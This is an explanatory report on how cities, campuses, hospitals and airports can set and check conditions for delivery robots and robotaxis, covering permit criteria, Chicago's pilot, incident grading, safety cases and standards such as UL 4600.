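A change of supplier tests how independent the review is. In May 2026 Starship, which had expanded to 67 campuses, announced that it was leaving the American campus market for grocery delivery. Avride took over 21 of those campuses, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026). At one of them, Bowling Green State University in Ohio, the marketing director for dining told Axios that the new robots should be safer because Avride uses identical technology in its robotaxis. But robotaxis do not wait on kerb ramps, so their record is little evidence of whether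 the new robots will avoid the problem that Ackerman met. The new robots are also much larger than the old ones, which is a good reason to repeat the full review.

Starship's departure also showed the limits of a site operator's power. North Carolina A&T State University announced on 10 June that its service would end two days later, and by then the robots had already stopped, according to Featherstone (2026). Miami University (2026), in Ohio, expected no immediate replacement. Notre Dame's dining service called the change "a vendor-driven decision", according to The Observer's *Notre Dame food delivery robots join mass exodus from college campuses* (2026). Starship Technologies said it had worked with all its campuses to keep service going through the start of the 2026–27 academic year, which is hard to reconcile with what happened at Miami and North Carolina A&T. Although a university can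 remove a company overnight, it needs a notice period in the contract to prevent the company from leaving just as suddenly.

Caterers are now making such commitments for many campuses at once. Robot.com has signed a seven-year agreement with Sodexo to expand its deliveries across the campuses where Sodexo runs the food service. A university that wants to refuse the robots on one of these campuses may end up in a dispute with Sodexo, so it would be wise to write a right of refusal into the catering contract before they arrive.

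### Airports and transit agencies

An airport can ask a robotaxi company for evidence that a city could not obtain, because the company wants the airport's passengers. Waymo's policy manager told the San Diego city council that the company had tested its cars at the city's airport for three months with the airport's leadership, KPBS reported. He said the aim was orderly and safe operation at the kerb. The length of the trial doesn't show how well the cars performed, so the airport would also want to know how many pick-ups they attempted, how often one blocked a lane and how long it took to move it. Airports also commonly charge taxis and ride-hailing cars for each trip, which gives them a financial reason to approve robotaxis.

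Transit agencies decide what may happen on their platforms. Moe and Andrews argue in Issues in Science and Technology that public acceptance can also determine whether robots remain in such places, citing New York's subway patrol robot. They recommend that public contracts require accessibility audits, incident reports, limits on the data that robots keep about passers-by, and disclosure of how many remote staff support the fleet. An agency can impose these requirements on a company it hires.

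### Hospitals

A hospital often approves a robot by buying it, so its tender sets the conditions that a permit otherwise would. Cooper Health's *Request for Proposal Autonomous Transport System* (2026), for example, calls for two robots that work from the first day with the New Jersey hospital group's lifts, secured doors and medical records system. The robots must move out of escape routes when a fire alarm sounds, and out of the way during a Code Blue, the emergency call for a patient whose heart or breathing has stopped.

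Bidders have to explain how they will meet the hospital's security standards and how strong a Wi-Fi signal the robots need. They must disclose past litigation and demonstrate the system in scenarios that the hospital sets and scores. Their price may cover only functions that exist or will be ready by the time of purchase. Their plan must include a pilot in controlled clinical areas before the fleet grows. The winning company remains responsible for the whole contract, even where specialists do the work. At Charlotte, by contrast, the university had no contract with the robot company.

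The tender is weaker on how to evaluate the robots once they are in use. Cooper Health wants to measure delivery time, delivery success rate, robot utilisation, porters' labour saved and tasks per day. A robot could do well on all five while regularly blocking the corridor outside intensive care. A buyer that also has to judge safety should count blocked corridors, near misses and every failure to clear the way in an emergency.

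### What researchers learned about getting permission

University researchers often put one or two robots in a public place for a short study, and they write about their failures more openly than companies do. A Glasgow team planned to place a talking robot in a student services centre to answer questions from new international students. They had sat beside the staff to learn what students ask and had agreed a date in January 2024. Shortly before that date, the centre's management changed for a second time, and the team learned by email that the deployment had been cancelled.

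*Into the Wild* (Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues, 2025) reports that the research team took several months to regain approval. They showed the managers videos of the robot and every dialogue it could hold, and explained that they needed only a table. They installed the robot just before the next academic year. At a Scottish charity for refugees, where one of the team had volunteered for two years, staff also refused at first, mostly because they had never seen the robot at work. They agreed after a demonstration, but asked for the robot to be placed in the lounge instead of the room where they advise visitors.

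Ashkenazi and colleagues conclude that live demonstrations and clear documentation matter as much as working technology. Their evidence comes from only two sites, but the problem of changing managers is common in large organisations. An approval should belong to an office rather than an individual manager, and should include written reasons. A new manager could still reverse it, but would know what the previous one had agreed to and why.

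*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes taking two wheeled rubbish bins to plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn for a total of 20 hours. The bins looked autonomous, but hidden researchers steered them. The team obtained an insurance certificate for any damage and written permission from the business improvement district, a local body that manages the plaza. Getting permission took considerable time, even though these districts were more approachable than other site owners.

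When the team temporarily moved to a triangular traffic island, people complained that the robots were putting them at risk, although the robots and the people steering them were the same. The island had a subway entrance in the middle and pharmacies nearby, so people walked through it differently. A permit for "plazas in downtown Brooklyn" would have treated such places as equivalent.

Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) wrote *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* to help others avoid these surprises. It covers 48 topics, drawn from their own deployments and from interviews with six other researchers. The topics are sorted by stage (before, during and after deployment) and by whether they concern the robot, the people who meet it or the public site. Before a deployment, for example, a team should visit the site at the hour when the robot will work, test the Wi-Fi in several spots,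 make sure emergency exits stay clear and give the public a way to reach someone.

One team member used the checklist in 2025 to prepare a robot for a university rotunda. It helped them anticipate the building managers' questions, which sped up the approval. The robot still broke down several hours into the deployment because the rotunda was busier than expected and a motor overheated. A single trial by one of its creators cannot show how well the checklist works in general. A commercial fleet would need a checklist that covers more, since researchers usually stand near their robot, while a delivery company's staff may be miles away.

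### ARC: one robot, one task, one site

A strict approach is to approve each combination of machine, job and place separately. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes this for robots in places such as care homes. Its framework, Autonomous Robotics Compliance, has three layers. Someone tests the AI model, an independent body certifies the complete robot, and the site operator and a named responsible person then assess whether the robot may do a particular kind of work at that site. Each approval in the third layer covers one identified robot, one class of task and one site. A robot approved to deliver meals in a care home would need a new approval to deliver them in a private house, or to help a resident out of bed.

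Each grant also has an autonomy level, from A0, where a person controls the robot remotely, to A5, where it works without supervision or limits. Nobody can currently earn A5, because Eide and Holt think the evidence doesn't support it. The caps on the other levels depend on the kind of contact with people and on how the software changes.

| Situation | Highest level allowed |
|---|---|
| The robot gives physical help | A2, supervised autonomy, with a person watching live |
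| The robot takes part in clinical procedures | A1, assistance to staff under continuous supervision |
| The software stays fixed or changes only through tested releases | A4, high autonomy within limits |
| The robot learns at the site | A3, autonomy under set conditions |
| The robot learns from the whole fleet | A2, unless the site has to clear each change |

Unlike an ordinary permit, the caps on learning address changes in a robot's behavior after approval. A robot that keeps learning may behave differently three months later, and the site operator has examined only the version it approved.

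In Eide and Holt's example, a robot that carries meals in a care home starts at A2 with a provisional grant. To reach A3, it must complete 400 supervised hours at the site with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. This limit covers only interventions that the robot's own behaviour made necessary. The robot must also score at least 98% for following its fallback procedure, in which it secures what it is holding, announces the problem, moves to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits.

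The scheme grades incidents from S1 to S3. An S1 incident is a departure from procedure without injury, and staff log it. An S2 incident is a minor injury or a near miss, and it automatically suspends the grant. An S3 incident is an injury that needs treatment or any harm to a vulnerable person, and it revokes the grant. Automatic suspension is the most useful part of the scheme for a site operator that is also the customer, because no manager has to choose between safety and keeping the service running.

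But somebody still has to grade the incident. Ackerman's account of the crossing in Pittsburgh describes a near miss, which would get the robot suspended, while Starship's second statement describes a wheelchair user going past a robot, which might not even count as S1. If the site operator's own staff choose between the two accounts, they again have a conflict of interest. An outside reviewer, or at least the disability office, should choose instead.

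Eide and Holt are promoting their own scheme. Their company, Wybe Labs, created both the certification and the authorisation layers and would presumably benefit if hospitals adopted them. They acknowledge that the thresholds are proposals and "not empirically validated optima". No deployment has yet shown that 400 hours is the right number, and 400 hours is too short to reveal much about rare injuries. The only study cited for the caps on physical and clinical work is about how older people perceive social robots.

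The scheme would also be expensive for a large fleet. Ohio State University uses 125 delivery robots, according to Axios. If each robot needed its own grant, the university would need 50,000 supervised hours, or about 25 people working full-time for a year. Robots with the same software and hardware could reasonably share most of those hours if they work the same routes.

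## What to require: the decision criteria

Chicago's delivery robots, like many others, began on a campus. Starship ran a pilot at the University of Illinois Chicago, and after more than a year the university approached the city about extending it to the surrounding community, according to the trade publication Grocery Dive. In 2022 the city council approved a wider pilot that other companies could join. According to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*, the transport department promised to find out whether the robots could work "safely and effectively without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't include a measurable threshold for failure, such as a number of blocked kerb ramps.

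### Making a condition usable

An official can enforce a condition if it has five parts: a quantity to measure, a threshold, a source of data, a person who judges the result, and a consequence for missing the threshold. The condition that robots "must operate safely" has none of these, so the company and the city could argue for months about whether a particular accident violated it.

In one such accident in Chicago in 2025, Anthony Jonas turned a corner near his apartment and stumbled over a robot, and its visibility flag cut his eyelid. He needed stitches, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. In what appears to be the same case, Serve Robotics said the man "simply walked away" with no visible marks, although it later processed a claim for him, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters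 in Chicago*. This injury might have gone uncounted under a permit that covered only injuries the company acknowledged, or only cases where a robot drove into someone.

A usable version could require the company to report any contact between a robot and a person within 24 hours, whichever of them was moving, and to keep the video. A named official in the transport department would decide whether the person was injured badly enough to need medical treatment, using the video and medical records as well as the company's account. After one such injury, the company would have to keep its robots off that street until the official accepted its explanation, and after a second within three months it would have to halve its fleet.

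These numbers are only examples, and a large fleet would need a threshold that accounts for how far its robots travel. The company would have to log many harmless bumps, but the city would no longer rely on the company to decide which ones were harmless.

### What three cities ask for

American cities have written rules for sidewalk robots with different aims. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) govern a commercial service. The San Francisco Public Works Code's *Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks*, in force since January 2018, allows companies to test robots but not to run a business with them. Boston is inviting companies to join a small trial, and its *Sidewalk delivery robots* page lists what the city expects of them.

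| | Los Angeles | San Francisco | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Commercial service | Testing only | Limited trial |
| Length of permit | One year, renewable | 180 days, plus up to two extensions of 90 days | None stated |
| Fleet | 75 robots per neighbourhood for each company, in up to six neighbourhoods | 3 per company, 9 in the whole city | 12 at first |
| Sidewalk speed | 5 mph | 3 mph | About 5 mph |
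| Weight | 100 lb | No limit stated | 150 lb with cargo |
| Person beside the robot | None required | Within 30 feet | None stated |
| Stuck or badly parked robot | Company must deal with it within two hours of the city's notice | The attendant is already there | Company must be able to lock down and remove its robots |

Limits on weight and speed are easy to check, and they can exclude whole products. Avride's robots weigh about 150 pounds, so they exceed the Los Angeles limit and would exceed Boston's when carrying a meal. San Francisco's lower speed limit cuts a robot's kinetic energy to about a third of what it would be at 5 mph.

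The penalties also differ. Los Angeles can shrink a company's fleet for poor performance, which gives officials a penalty for moderate failures. San Francisco can fine a company up to $1,000 a day for each violation, but if a breach creates a significant risk to the public, the director must revoke the permit at once, and the company can never get another. A director might therefore hesitate to call a risk "significant."

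### Obstruction, emergencies and access

A small trial may have no serious injuries, so a city will probably learn more, and sooner, from how often robots get in the way. CBS News reported that obstruction was also the most common complaint Chicago residents submitted to a petition against the robots.

Los Angeles bars robots from waiting on kerb ramps, corners and crossings or at bus stops, and from staying anywhere on a sidewalk for more than an hour. Companies must also leave enough room for pedestrians and disabled people, but the city doesn't specify how much. San Francisco requires sidewalks used for robot tests to have an effective width of six feet, or room for both the test and a disabled person's path of travel. A two-foot-wide robot would leave four feet on a six-foot path, enough for one wheelchair but not for two to pass each other.

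San Francisco Public Works' *Application for Revocable Temporary Occupancy Permit* (2025) requires route maps that show the width of every sidewalk and crossing. A city that combined these maps with Los Angeles's list of places where robots may not wait could reject a bad route before any robot used it.

A permit should also require robots to stop at emergency tape and state how many minutes a company has to clear an area in an emergency. In 2022, a Serve robot drove under police tape at Hollywood High School, where officers were investigating a reported shooting that turned out to be a hoax, according to 404 Media. Los Angeles can order a company to deactivate and remove every robot in an area during an emergency, but its rule sets no time limit. Such an order would have come too late at the school because the robot was already inside the tape.

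Blind people may not know that a robot is there. San Francisco requires robots to make a warning noise, and Los Angeles requires a raised sign with Braille so that a blind person can identify the robot and report it. The sign helps only someone who has already found the robot or walked into it, so a city would do well to require both.

### Privacy and data use

Each Coco robot has five cameras that record constantly, and Coco's website describes a "massive and growing" video collection that it uses to develop autonomous navigation, according to CBS News. In 2023 Serve gave footage from one of its robots to the Los Angeles police, 404 Media reported. The same recording can therefore help a robot avoid a pedestrian, train the company's software and serve as police evidence. A passer-by might accept the first use and object to the other two, so a permit should treat each use separately.

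None of the three cities does this well. Los Angeles promises that police will need a court order or other legal process to get the trip data that companies send to the city, but this doesn't cover the video that the companies keep. Its rules also forbid companies to store customers' personal information abroad, but they don't extend this protection to passers-by. San Francisco requires a written privacy policy without specifying what companies must promise in it. It also makes companies hand over their test data every month, including photographs, which helps the city investigate incidents but creates a second collection of street images. Boston asks companies to "be thoughtful" about not collecting information that identifies residents.

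A usable rule could require companies to delete street video after seven days unless it shows an incident, and to refuse police requests that have no legal force. A city auditor would check a sample of each company's records, and the permit would set a fine for each breach. Whether companies may keep video for training is harder to settle, because they use it to improve their robots and the improvements may prevent collisions. One compromise would let them keep it for training only after blurring faces and number plates.

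### Benefits, jobs and public costs

Los Angeles requires companies to report the number of deliveries and the distance, duration and route of each. These figures show how much the service is used, but not what would have happened without it. A Serve spokesperson argued in Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* that the robots help replace the two-ton cars that make about 90% of last-mile deliveries. The benefit could be large if they do, but robots may also replace bicycles. Chicago has a courier company, Cut Cats, whose staff all cycle.

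Delivery app companies have the best evidence on whether robots replace car trips. Restaurant employees in Chicago said the app, not the restaurant, assigns each order to a human driver or a robot, according to CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed*. The companies probably have records of how often similar orders nearby went by car. A city could make a monthly summary of those records a condition of the permit, which would be much better evidence than a count of deliveries.

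The three cities ask little about workers. San Francisco asks how a company has considered labour disputes with its own workforce, but not about couriers who work for somebody else. Los Angeles may ask companies to complete surveys about job creation. Boston mentions harm to delivery workers as a risk, but doesn't include it in the four questions it hopes to answer. A dispatcher at Cut Cats told the Chicago Sun-Times, in *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026), that robots had not been a problem so far but could become one. A city that cares about this should collect figures on couriers' orders and earnings before the robots arrive, so that it can compare later figures with them. It should also say openly that jobs are one of its criteria, to avoid the confusion of motives in Minneapolis's rule on human monitors.

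Public cost is easier to measure. Los Angeles charges a company $10,000 a year for up to 50 robots and $20,000 for more than 50. A company with 50 robots pays $200 per robot, while one with the maximum of 450 would pay about $44. The biggest fleets probably cause the most complaints and inspections, so a fee per robot would match the city's costs better. Companies must also reimburse the city when city crews move a robot, and put up a bond of $100 per robot in case they don't pay.

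### Whether the company can respond

Los Angeles requires a staffed operations centre in the city, a contact person available 24 hours a day, and a toll-free number displayed on every robot. A company that ignores complaints made through 311, the city's non-emergency line, may lose part of its fleet.

The two-hour limit for stuck and badly parked robots comes close to having all five parts of a usable criterion. Its weakness is that the two hours start only when the city notifies the company. A wheelchair user who finds a ramp blocked at night may first have to wait for the city to pass on the complaint. The limit should run from the first report by anyone or from when the robot's software detects that it is stuck, whichever is earlier. A city can also test the company's claims by calling the number on a Saturday night before it signs the permit.

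### The Chicago pilot

Chicago's council allowed the robots under an Emerging Business Permit, a two-year licence for businesses that fit no existing category. The council defined the machines and confined them to approved zones, but left the detailed terms to the city's transport and business departments. The pilot was announced as "small-scale", with no number of robots given.

Chicago licensed Coco to run food delivery robots in November 2024, and the company started in the West Loop and Fulton Market areas. Serve followed in September 2025 with 50 robots in 14 neighbourhoods, and by February 2026 the two companies had about 100 robots in the city. Coco's staff watch their robots constantly, while Serve's robots mostly drive themselves, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026). Both companies send the city monthly reports, and the permit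 requires them to report injuries. But the city did not create a 311 category for complaints about the robots until December 2025, more than a year after it licensed Coco.

By then Josh Robertson, who lives in Lincoln Park, had started a petition asking the city to pause the pilot until it had released its findings on safety and disability access, held a public hearing and set clear rules. About 800 people had signed by November 2025 and more than 4,600 by October 2026. People can also describe incidents on the petition form, and they had submitted more than 350 reports by 8 December 2025 and about 850 by February 2026.

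The petition's 850 reports are good evidence of the kinds of trouble residents say they have had, but not of how often it occurs. The two companies logged nearly 30,000 miles in Chicago in 2025, so 850 reports would mean one incident every 35 miles. The companies reported only a handful of safety incidents, and five would mean one every 6,000 miles. Neither figure is a usable measure of safety. Nobody has verified the petition's reports or removed duplicates, some describe events in 2026, and people who dislike the robots are more likely to fill in the form. The companies' count includes a robot recovered from a canal but may omit cases where a pedestrian had to step into the road.

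On 22 March 2026 a Serve robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter in West Town, and two days later a Coco robot did the same at another shelter. Nobody was hurt. The causes were different, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026). Serve's chief executive said three sensors had failed at once, and the company made its robots slow down near shelters. At Coco, a remote operator had chosen to steer through the shelter in dim light that made the glass hard to see. Coco retrained its operators and told them never to steer through shelters. A permit review that tested only the robot's software would have missed the cause of the second crash, so permit criteria need to cover remote operators too.

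The companies paid for the repairs. Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what worked and what needed improvement. That was partly true, since the crashes revealed faults that the companies then tried to fix. But he could have said the same after ten crashes, because the city had not publicly said how many would be too many.

On 31 August, at least 12 Coco robots blocked a sidewalk on North Clark Street in Chicago. A "deployment error" had made several of them change route at the same time as they left their base, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Coco apologised and said its staff had cleared the robots within minutes and added safeguards, according to *World Journal*. A two-hour limit like the one in Los Angeles would not have applied to such a short blockage. A limit on how many robots may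 leave a base at once, or stand on the same block, would address the problem more directly.

In October two class-action lawsuits accused Coco and Serve of using their cameras to collect people's facial and hand data in breach of Illinois's biometric privacy law. Both companies deny it, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*. Coco called its suit frivolous and said it had collected no biometric data in Chicago. Serve said its systems are not designed to identify individuals. The denials may well be correct, but residents can't learn from them how much ordinary video the companies keep. If the permit had given the city the right to audit the recordings, officials could have checked without waiting for a court.

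In December Serve expanded to Chicago's South Side, where the owner of the restaurant Soul Veg City welcomed a service that the North Side already had. Serve now works with more than 670 restaurants in 15 of the city's wards and plans to enter five more neighbourhoods in 2027, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*. Food On Demand reported that Coco has said hundreds of its robots will serve the Chicago area. That number is hard to reconcile with a small-scale pilot. The programme expires in May 2027 unless the council extends it.

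Chicago's advance announcements mostly covered procedure: permits, zones and an evaluation. The city named safety, convenience and fewer car trips as aims, but set no figures for judging whether the pilot had met them. The council could still set some before it votes. For example, it could publish the monthly reports and decide now how many blocked ramps per 1,000 deliveries would rule out an extension. Thresholds it chose after seeing the results would be less convincing, because supporters and opponents could each pick the number that suited them.

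### What a city can trade and what it can't

Many of these criteria can reasonably offset one another. A city might accept a louder warning noise in return for fewer collisions, or allow a larger fleet if the company serves poorer areas. Los Angeles already makes the second kind of trade by letting companies add up to three neighbourhoods with low scores on its equity index. Money can also compensate for some harms, such as broken glass and demands on staff time.

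A discount for customers or a fee paid to the city does not make up for blocking a wheelchair route, because the person stuck in the road gains nothing from the deliveries and may have no other way home. Averages can hide this problem. If robots blocked a ramp on 1% of the 20,000 deliveries that Serve reported in Glendale, they would block a ramp 200 times. A mapping error like the one Starship first blamed in Pittsburgh could cause many of those blockages at the same corner, affecting the same few people.

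But no company can promise that a robot will never break down on a ramp, and a city that ended services after a single breakdown would soon have none left. The strict rule should apply to what the company chooses: its routes, its waiting places and the number of robots it sends out. The city should reject a route that leaves too little room, however popular the service is. For breakdowns, it can set a short retrieval time and reduce the fleet if the company keeps missing it. The city should handle clear access for ambulances and fire engines the same way.

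### Whether long lists of conditions amount to a ban

Companies object that every restriction on robots keeps cars on the road. Alex Nelson, who manages Serve's Chicago fleet, told WBEZ that a burrito the robot doesn't carry will arrive in a car or truck, and asked opponents whether they were happy with that. The objection is serious because a car can do far more harm than a delivery robot. It could be even stronger for robotaxis. If they injure fewer people per mile than human drivers in comparable conditions, delaying them for a year means more people are injured, even though nobody can identify who would have been spared.

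San Francisco's rules show how conditions can keep a robot delivery service out. A company may test up to three robots for at most 360 days, with an attendant near each one, and must go through a public hearing before it starts. If anyone appeals, it cannot operate until the board of supervisors has decided. These are terms for testing, and no company could make money from deliveries under them.

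Whether a company can meet the conditions at a reasonable cost matters more than the length of the rules. The Los Angeles rules run to 14 pages, yet robots have been delivering there for years, while San Francisco forbids commercial use in a single sentence. Delivery robots already record where they go and when they stop, so reporting every stop on a kerb ramp should be cheap. An attendant for every robot is very expensive and would be hard to justify after the first few weeks.

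The safety argument also depends on how many car trips the robots replace, which a city can check. If most of the robots' orders would otherwise have gone by bicycle, refusing the robots keeps few cars on the road. A company that wants credit for replacing cars should therefore be willing to help the city count the car trips replaced. In return, the city should review its list of conditions and delete any that it wouldn't act on if the company missed them.

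### What consultation can establish

Most of the people who answered Alderman Daniel La Spata's survey in Chicago strongly opposed more robots in his ward, and the share rose to 91% when responses from outside the ward were included. In the 34th Ward, where Coco's robots had been running for about a year, Alderman Bill Conway told Axios that his office had received only a handful of questions. The robots may have caused less trouble there, or residents may not have been asked in the same way. Neither the open survey nor the small number of questions is enough to tell which explanation is right. Surveying a random sample of residents would give a better estimate of opinion, but it wouldn't measure how often robots block the way.

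Consultation is more useful for finding out what to measure than for showing that robots are safe. Boston spoke to its disability commission, a pedestrian group and others before it wrote its application form. It also held workshops at three library branches, where dozens of children moved around delivery robots and suggested how the machines should signal to people. These workshops could show which behaviour confused children, early enough for the city to change its requirements. They were not proof of safety, because a robot company helped run them and a library is much calmer than a sidewalk at lunchtime.

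Research on other kinds of AI in public space suggests that discussion can reduce some disagreements about criteria but may not settle them. In *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, Mushkani (2026) studied software that scores photographs of streets or generates images for planners. Residents of Montréal rated pictures of 20 streets individually, discussed them in small groups and then agreed on a group rating. The discussion led some people to interpret the criteria differently, so the group ratings were not simply averages of the individual ones. In a related thesis, *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) reports that people agreed more about some visible features than about social qualities such as inclusivity. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria but did not end the disagreement.

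Only 12 people took part in that exercise, and none was judging a robot. Still, something similar seems likely on a sidewalk. Residents could probably agree on whether a wheelchair can get past a robot, but not on whether a street full of robots is still pleasant to walk along. Mushkani proposes that cities keep a public register that separates matters they can measure against an agreed benchmark from those that remain contested. For delivery robots, the measurable matters would include path widths and retrieval times. Elected members would have to vote on the contested matters, and should not present the result as a technical finding.

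Mushkani also distinguishes consulting people from giving them power. Under the proposal, a standing panel of residents could recommend a pause, and one trigger would be a cluster of complaints that pointed to systematic harm. This would be a sensible use for the 850 reports in Chicago. They can't show how often the robots cause harm, but a city could have agreed beforehand to send an inspector within a week if it received 50 reports about the same few blocks.

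## The company's safety case and who checks it

Once a city has set its criteria, a company will usually say that its machines already meet them, and it may present its argument and evidence in a safety case. The California DMV's rules require the case to show that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The rules also cover making an injury worse, which might include delaying an ambulance. They probably don't cover a robot that only blocks a wheelchair user's way.

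"Unreasonable" can be interpreted in many ways. United Nations and European Union regulations use the same idea and take human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). That baseline suits a robotaxi but is harder to apply to a delivery robot, because a person might otherwise deliver the same meal by bicycle or by car.

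### A robot crosses the street

A safety case starts with one claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims that somebody can check. The short, invented case below is for a delivery robot at a crosswalk without traffic lights.

| Part of the case | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The robot can use this crosswalk without an unreasonable risk of injury to anyone |
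| Operating domain | A 48-foot-wide street with a 30 mph limit, in dry daylight, with the robot moving at 5 mph |
| Hazards | A car hits the robot or swerves to avoid it; the robot hits a pedestrian; the robot stops in the road |
| Sub-claims | The robot sets off only if no car can reach it before it has crossed; it gives way to people; staff can move it within two minutes |
| Evidence | Tests in which the robot reliably detected cars 350 feet away; 500 supervised crossings; timed drills with remote staff |
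| Assumptions | Drivers keep to the limit; nothing blocks the robot's view; the mobile connection works |

The claim about cars is based on the robot's crossing time, which is 6.5 seconds at 5 mph. A car at 30 mph covers 288 feet in that time, so a robot that can detect it from 350 feet away has about 60 feet to spare.

But if drivers on this street actually do 40 mph, a car that was just out of range when the robot set off will arrive after 6 seconds, with the robot still in the road. The problem is worse if a rough surface slows the robot to 3 mph, because it will then be 13 feet from the far kerb when a car at the legal speed arrives. The drivers may well brake, but the company claimed that none of them would have to. A city engineer could check the speeds in an afternoon with a radar gun.

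The evidence can also be too limited to support the company's claim. Sensor tests in dry daylight don't support a plan to deliver dinners in November, when it may be dark and wet. Similarly, 500 crossings without a collision provide little evidence about the risk of rare collisions.

The table's most serious omission is that a robot waiting to cross may block the kerb ramp and leave a wheelchair user in the road, as Emily Ackerman reported in Pittsburgh. The company could prove every sub-claim above and still have this problem, because nobody thought to ask about it. The invented case also assumes that remote staff will use good judgement, although a remote operator steered one of Chicago's robots through a bus shelter.

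### A signature or a reviewed case

New York City relies heavily on the applicant's word. *Notice of Adoption*, a 2021 rule from the city's transport department (NYC DOT), requires a company that wants to test autonomous vehicles to first get the state's approval and then certify to the city that its vehicles will operate there "more safely than a human driver".

The city applies this promise to the vehicle and the trained person in the driver's seat together, and state law requires that person to be there. A company could therefore sign it truthfully even if its software drove worse on its own than a human.

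Besides a signed certification, NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicle Demonstration or Testing Permit Program Application Checklist* requires three years of crash reports, a safety plan and a test drive with city officials. It also covers traffic violations from the past year, but only those that the company has determined its vehicles or test drivers committed. Under the rule, the city may refuse a company that has an unsafe record in any city or doesn't submit the certification, but an unconvincing certification isn't a listed reason for refusal.

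Reason Foundation's *New York City’s misguided automated vehicle rules*, a think tank commentary, objects that the city gives companies no realistic guidance on how to meet its safety requirement. The objection is fair, because the rule doesn't say which harms count or whether the human driver used for comparison is average, careful or drunk.

Waymo tested eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn under this system until its permits expired on 31 March 2026. It reported no crashes, according to Infobae's *El permiso de Waymo para probar vehículos autónomos expira en Nueva York* (2026). The city also required Waymo to report how often the person at the wheel took over, which would be more informative about the software than crashes. But Streetsblog NYC's opinion piece *With Waymo Testing Halted, We Have A Rare Chance To Get Ahead* (2026) reports that Waymo declined to share its findings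 with the public, and argues that any future permit should require independent disclosure of data.

A company can also avoid the certification if the city accepts that its product isn't autonomous. Tesla's Cybercabs appeared in New York in the late summer of 2026 without a city permit. *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that the transport department said none was necessary because Tesla was testing a "supervised" system with a person in the driver's seat. Waymo's eight cars also had a person in the driver's seat, so the distinction depends on what the system is designed to do, and the company knows most about that. California's regulators give themselves more discretion, and may use demonstrations, other agencies' reports and even news coverage to decide whether a vehicle counts as autonomous.

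Since April 2026, California has also required a safety case covering a vehicle's hardware, software and operations, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must address 14 topics, including maintenance, cybersecurity and misuse by passengers, or justify any omission. A company that wants to run cars without a driver must report the average and maximum delay in the link between a vehicle and its remote staff, and explain how it tested that the system can handle those delays. It must also give examples of safety incidents it detected and describe how it responded.

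The department then reviews the substance of the application and may consult outside experts. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends the safety case requirement to commercial service and requires an updated safety case for certain permit changes. According to the law firm Covington, these include changes to the automation level or the days of operation. The firm contrasts this with the federal system, in which companies may submit a voluntary self-assessment that the government neither approves nor comments on.

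California's reviewers still see mostly what the company chooses to describe. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department wants an account of how the evidence supports the case because the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". That is reasonable, since no agency could read all of it, but a summary can make a weak test look strong. A reviewer should use the department's power to request the raw results behind a few of the most important claims. For the robot at the crosswalk, the obvious choice would be the tests of how far it can see.

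### What the standards cover

The best-known standard for safety cases is UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL. Its third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was still the latest in June 2026. It covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for a vehicle that operates without human supervision. The argument also covers the people who maintain the vehicle and those who encounter it on the street.

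UL designed its UL 4600 standard around cars. The first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), contained long lists of prompts for light road vehicles. Many of these prompts would suit other machines, but UL did not specifically try to write prompts for them. The third edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). A delivery robot company can use the standard, but would be wise to add its own prompts about kerb ramps, glass bus shelters and people with white canes.

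*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains how several standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) fit together. ISO 26262 concerns faults, such as the three sensors that failed at once on Serve's robot in Chicago. ISO 21448 concerns equipment that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a camera that can't make out glass in dim light. Neither standard is sufficient for a self-driving vehicle, so companies use UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to cover the whole system.

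If a company conforms to these standards, a council can expect that it has worked through a long list of dangers methodically, which is useful to know about a young company. Conformity doesn't establish that the robots will injure few enough people for the council to accept, or that the assumptions hold on the council's streets. California's regulators accept that no single standard covers everything, so they require companies to explain which ones they used.

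### How Waymo approves its own releases

The company has to decide for itself that a new version is ready before any regulator sees a safety case. Waymo has described its process in unusual detail. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it releases a new combination of vehicle and software.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
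|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance | How it handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
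| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Performance in traffic-law tests and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
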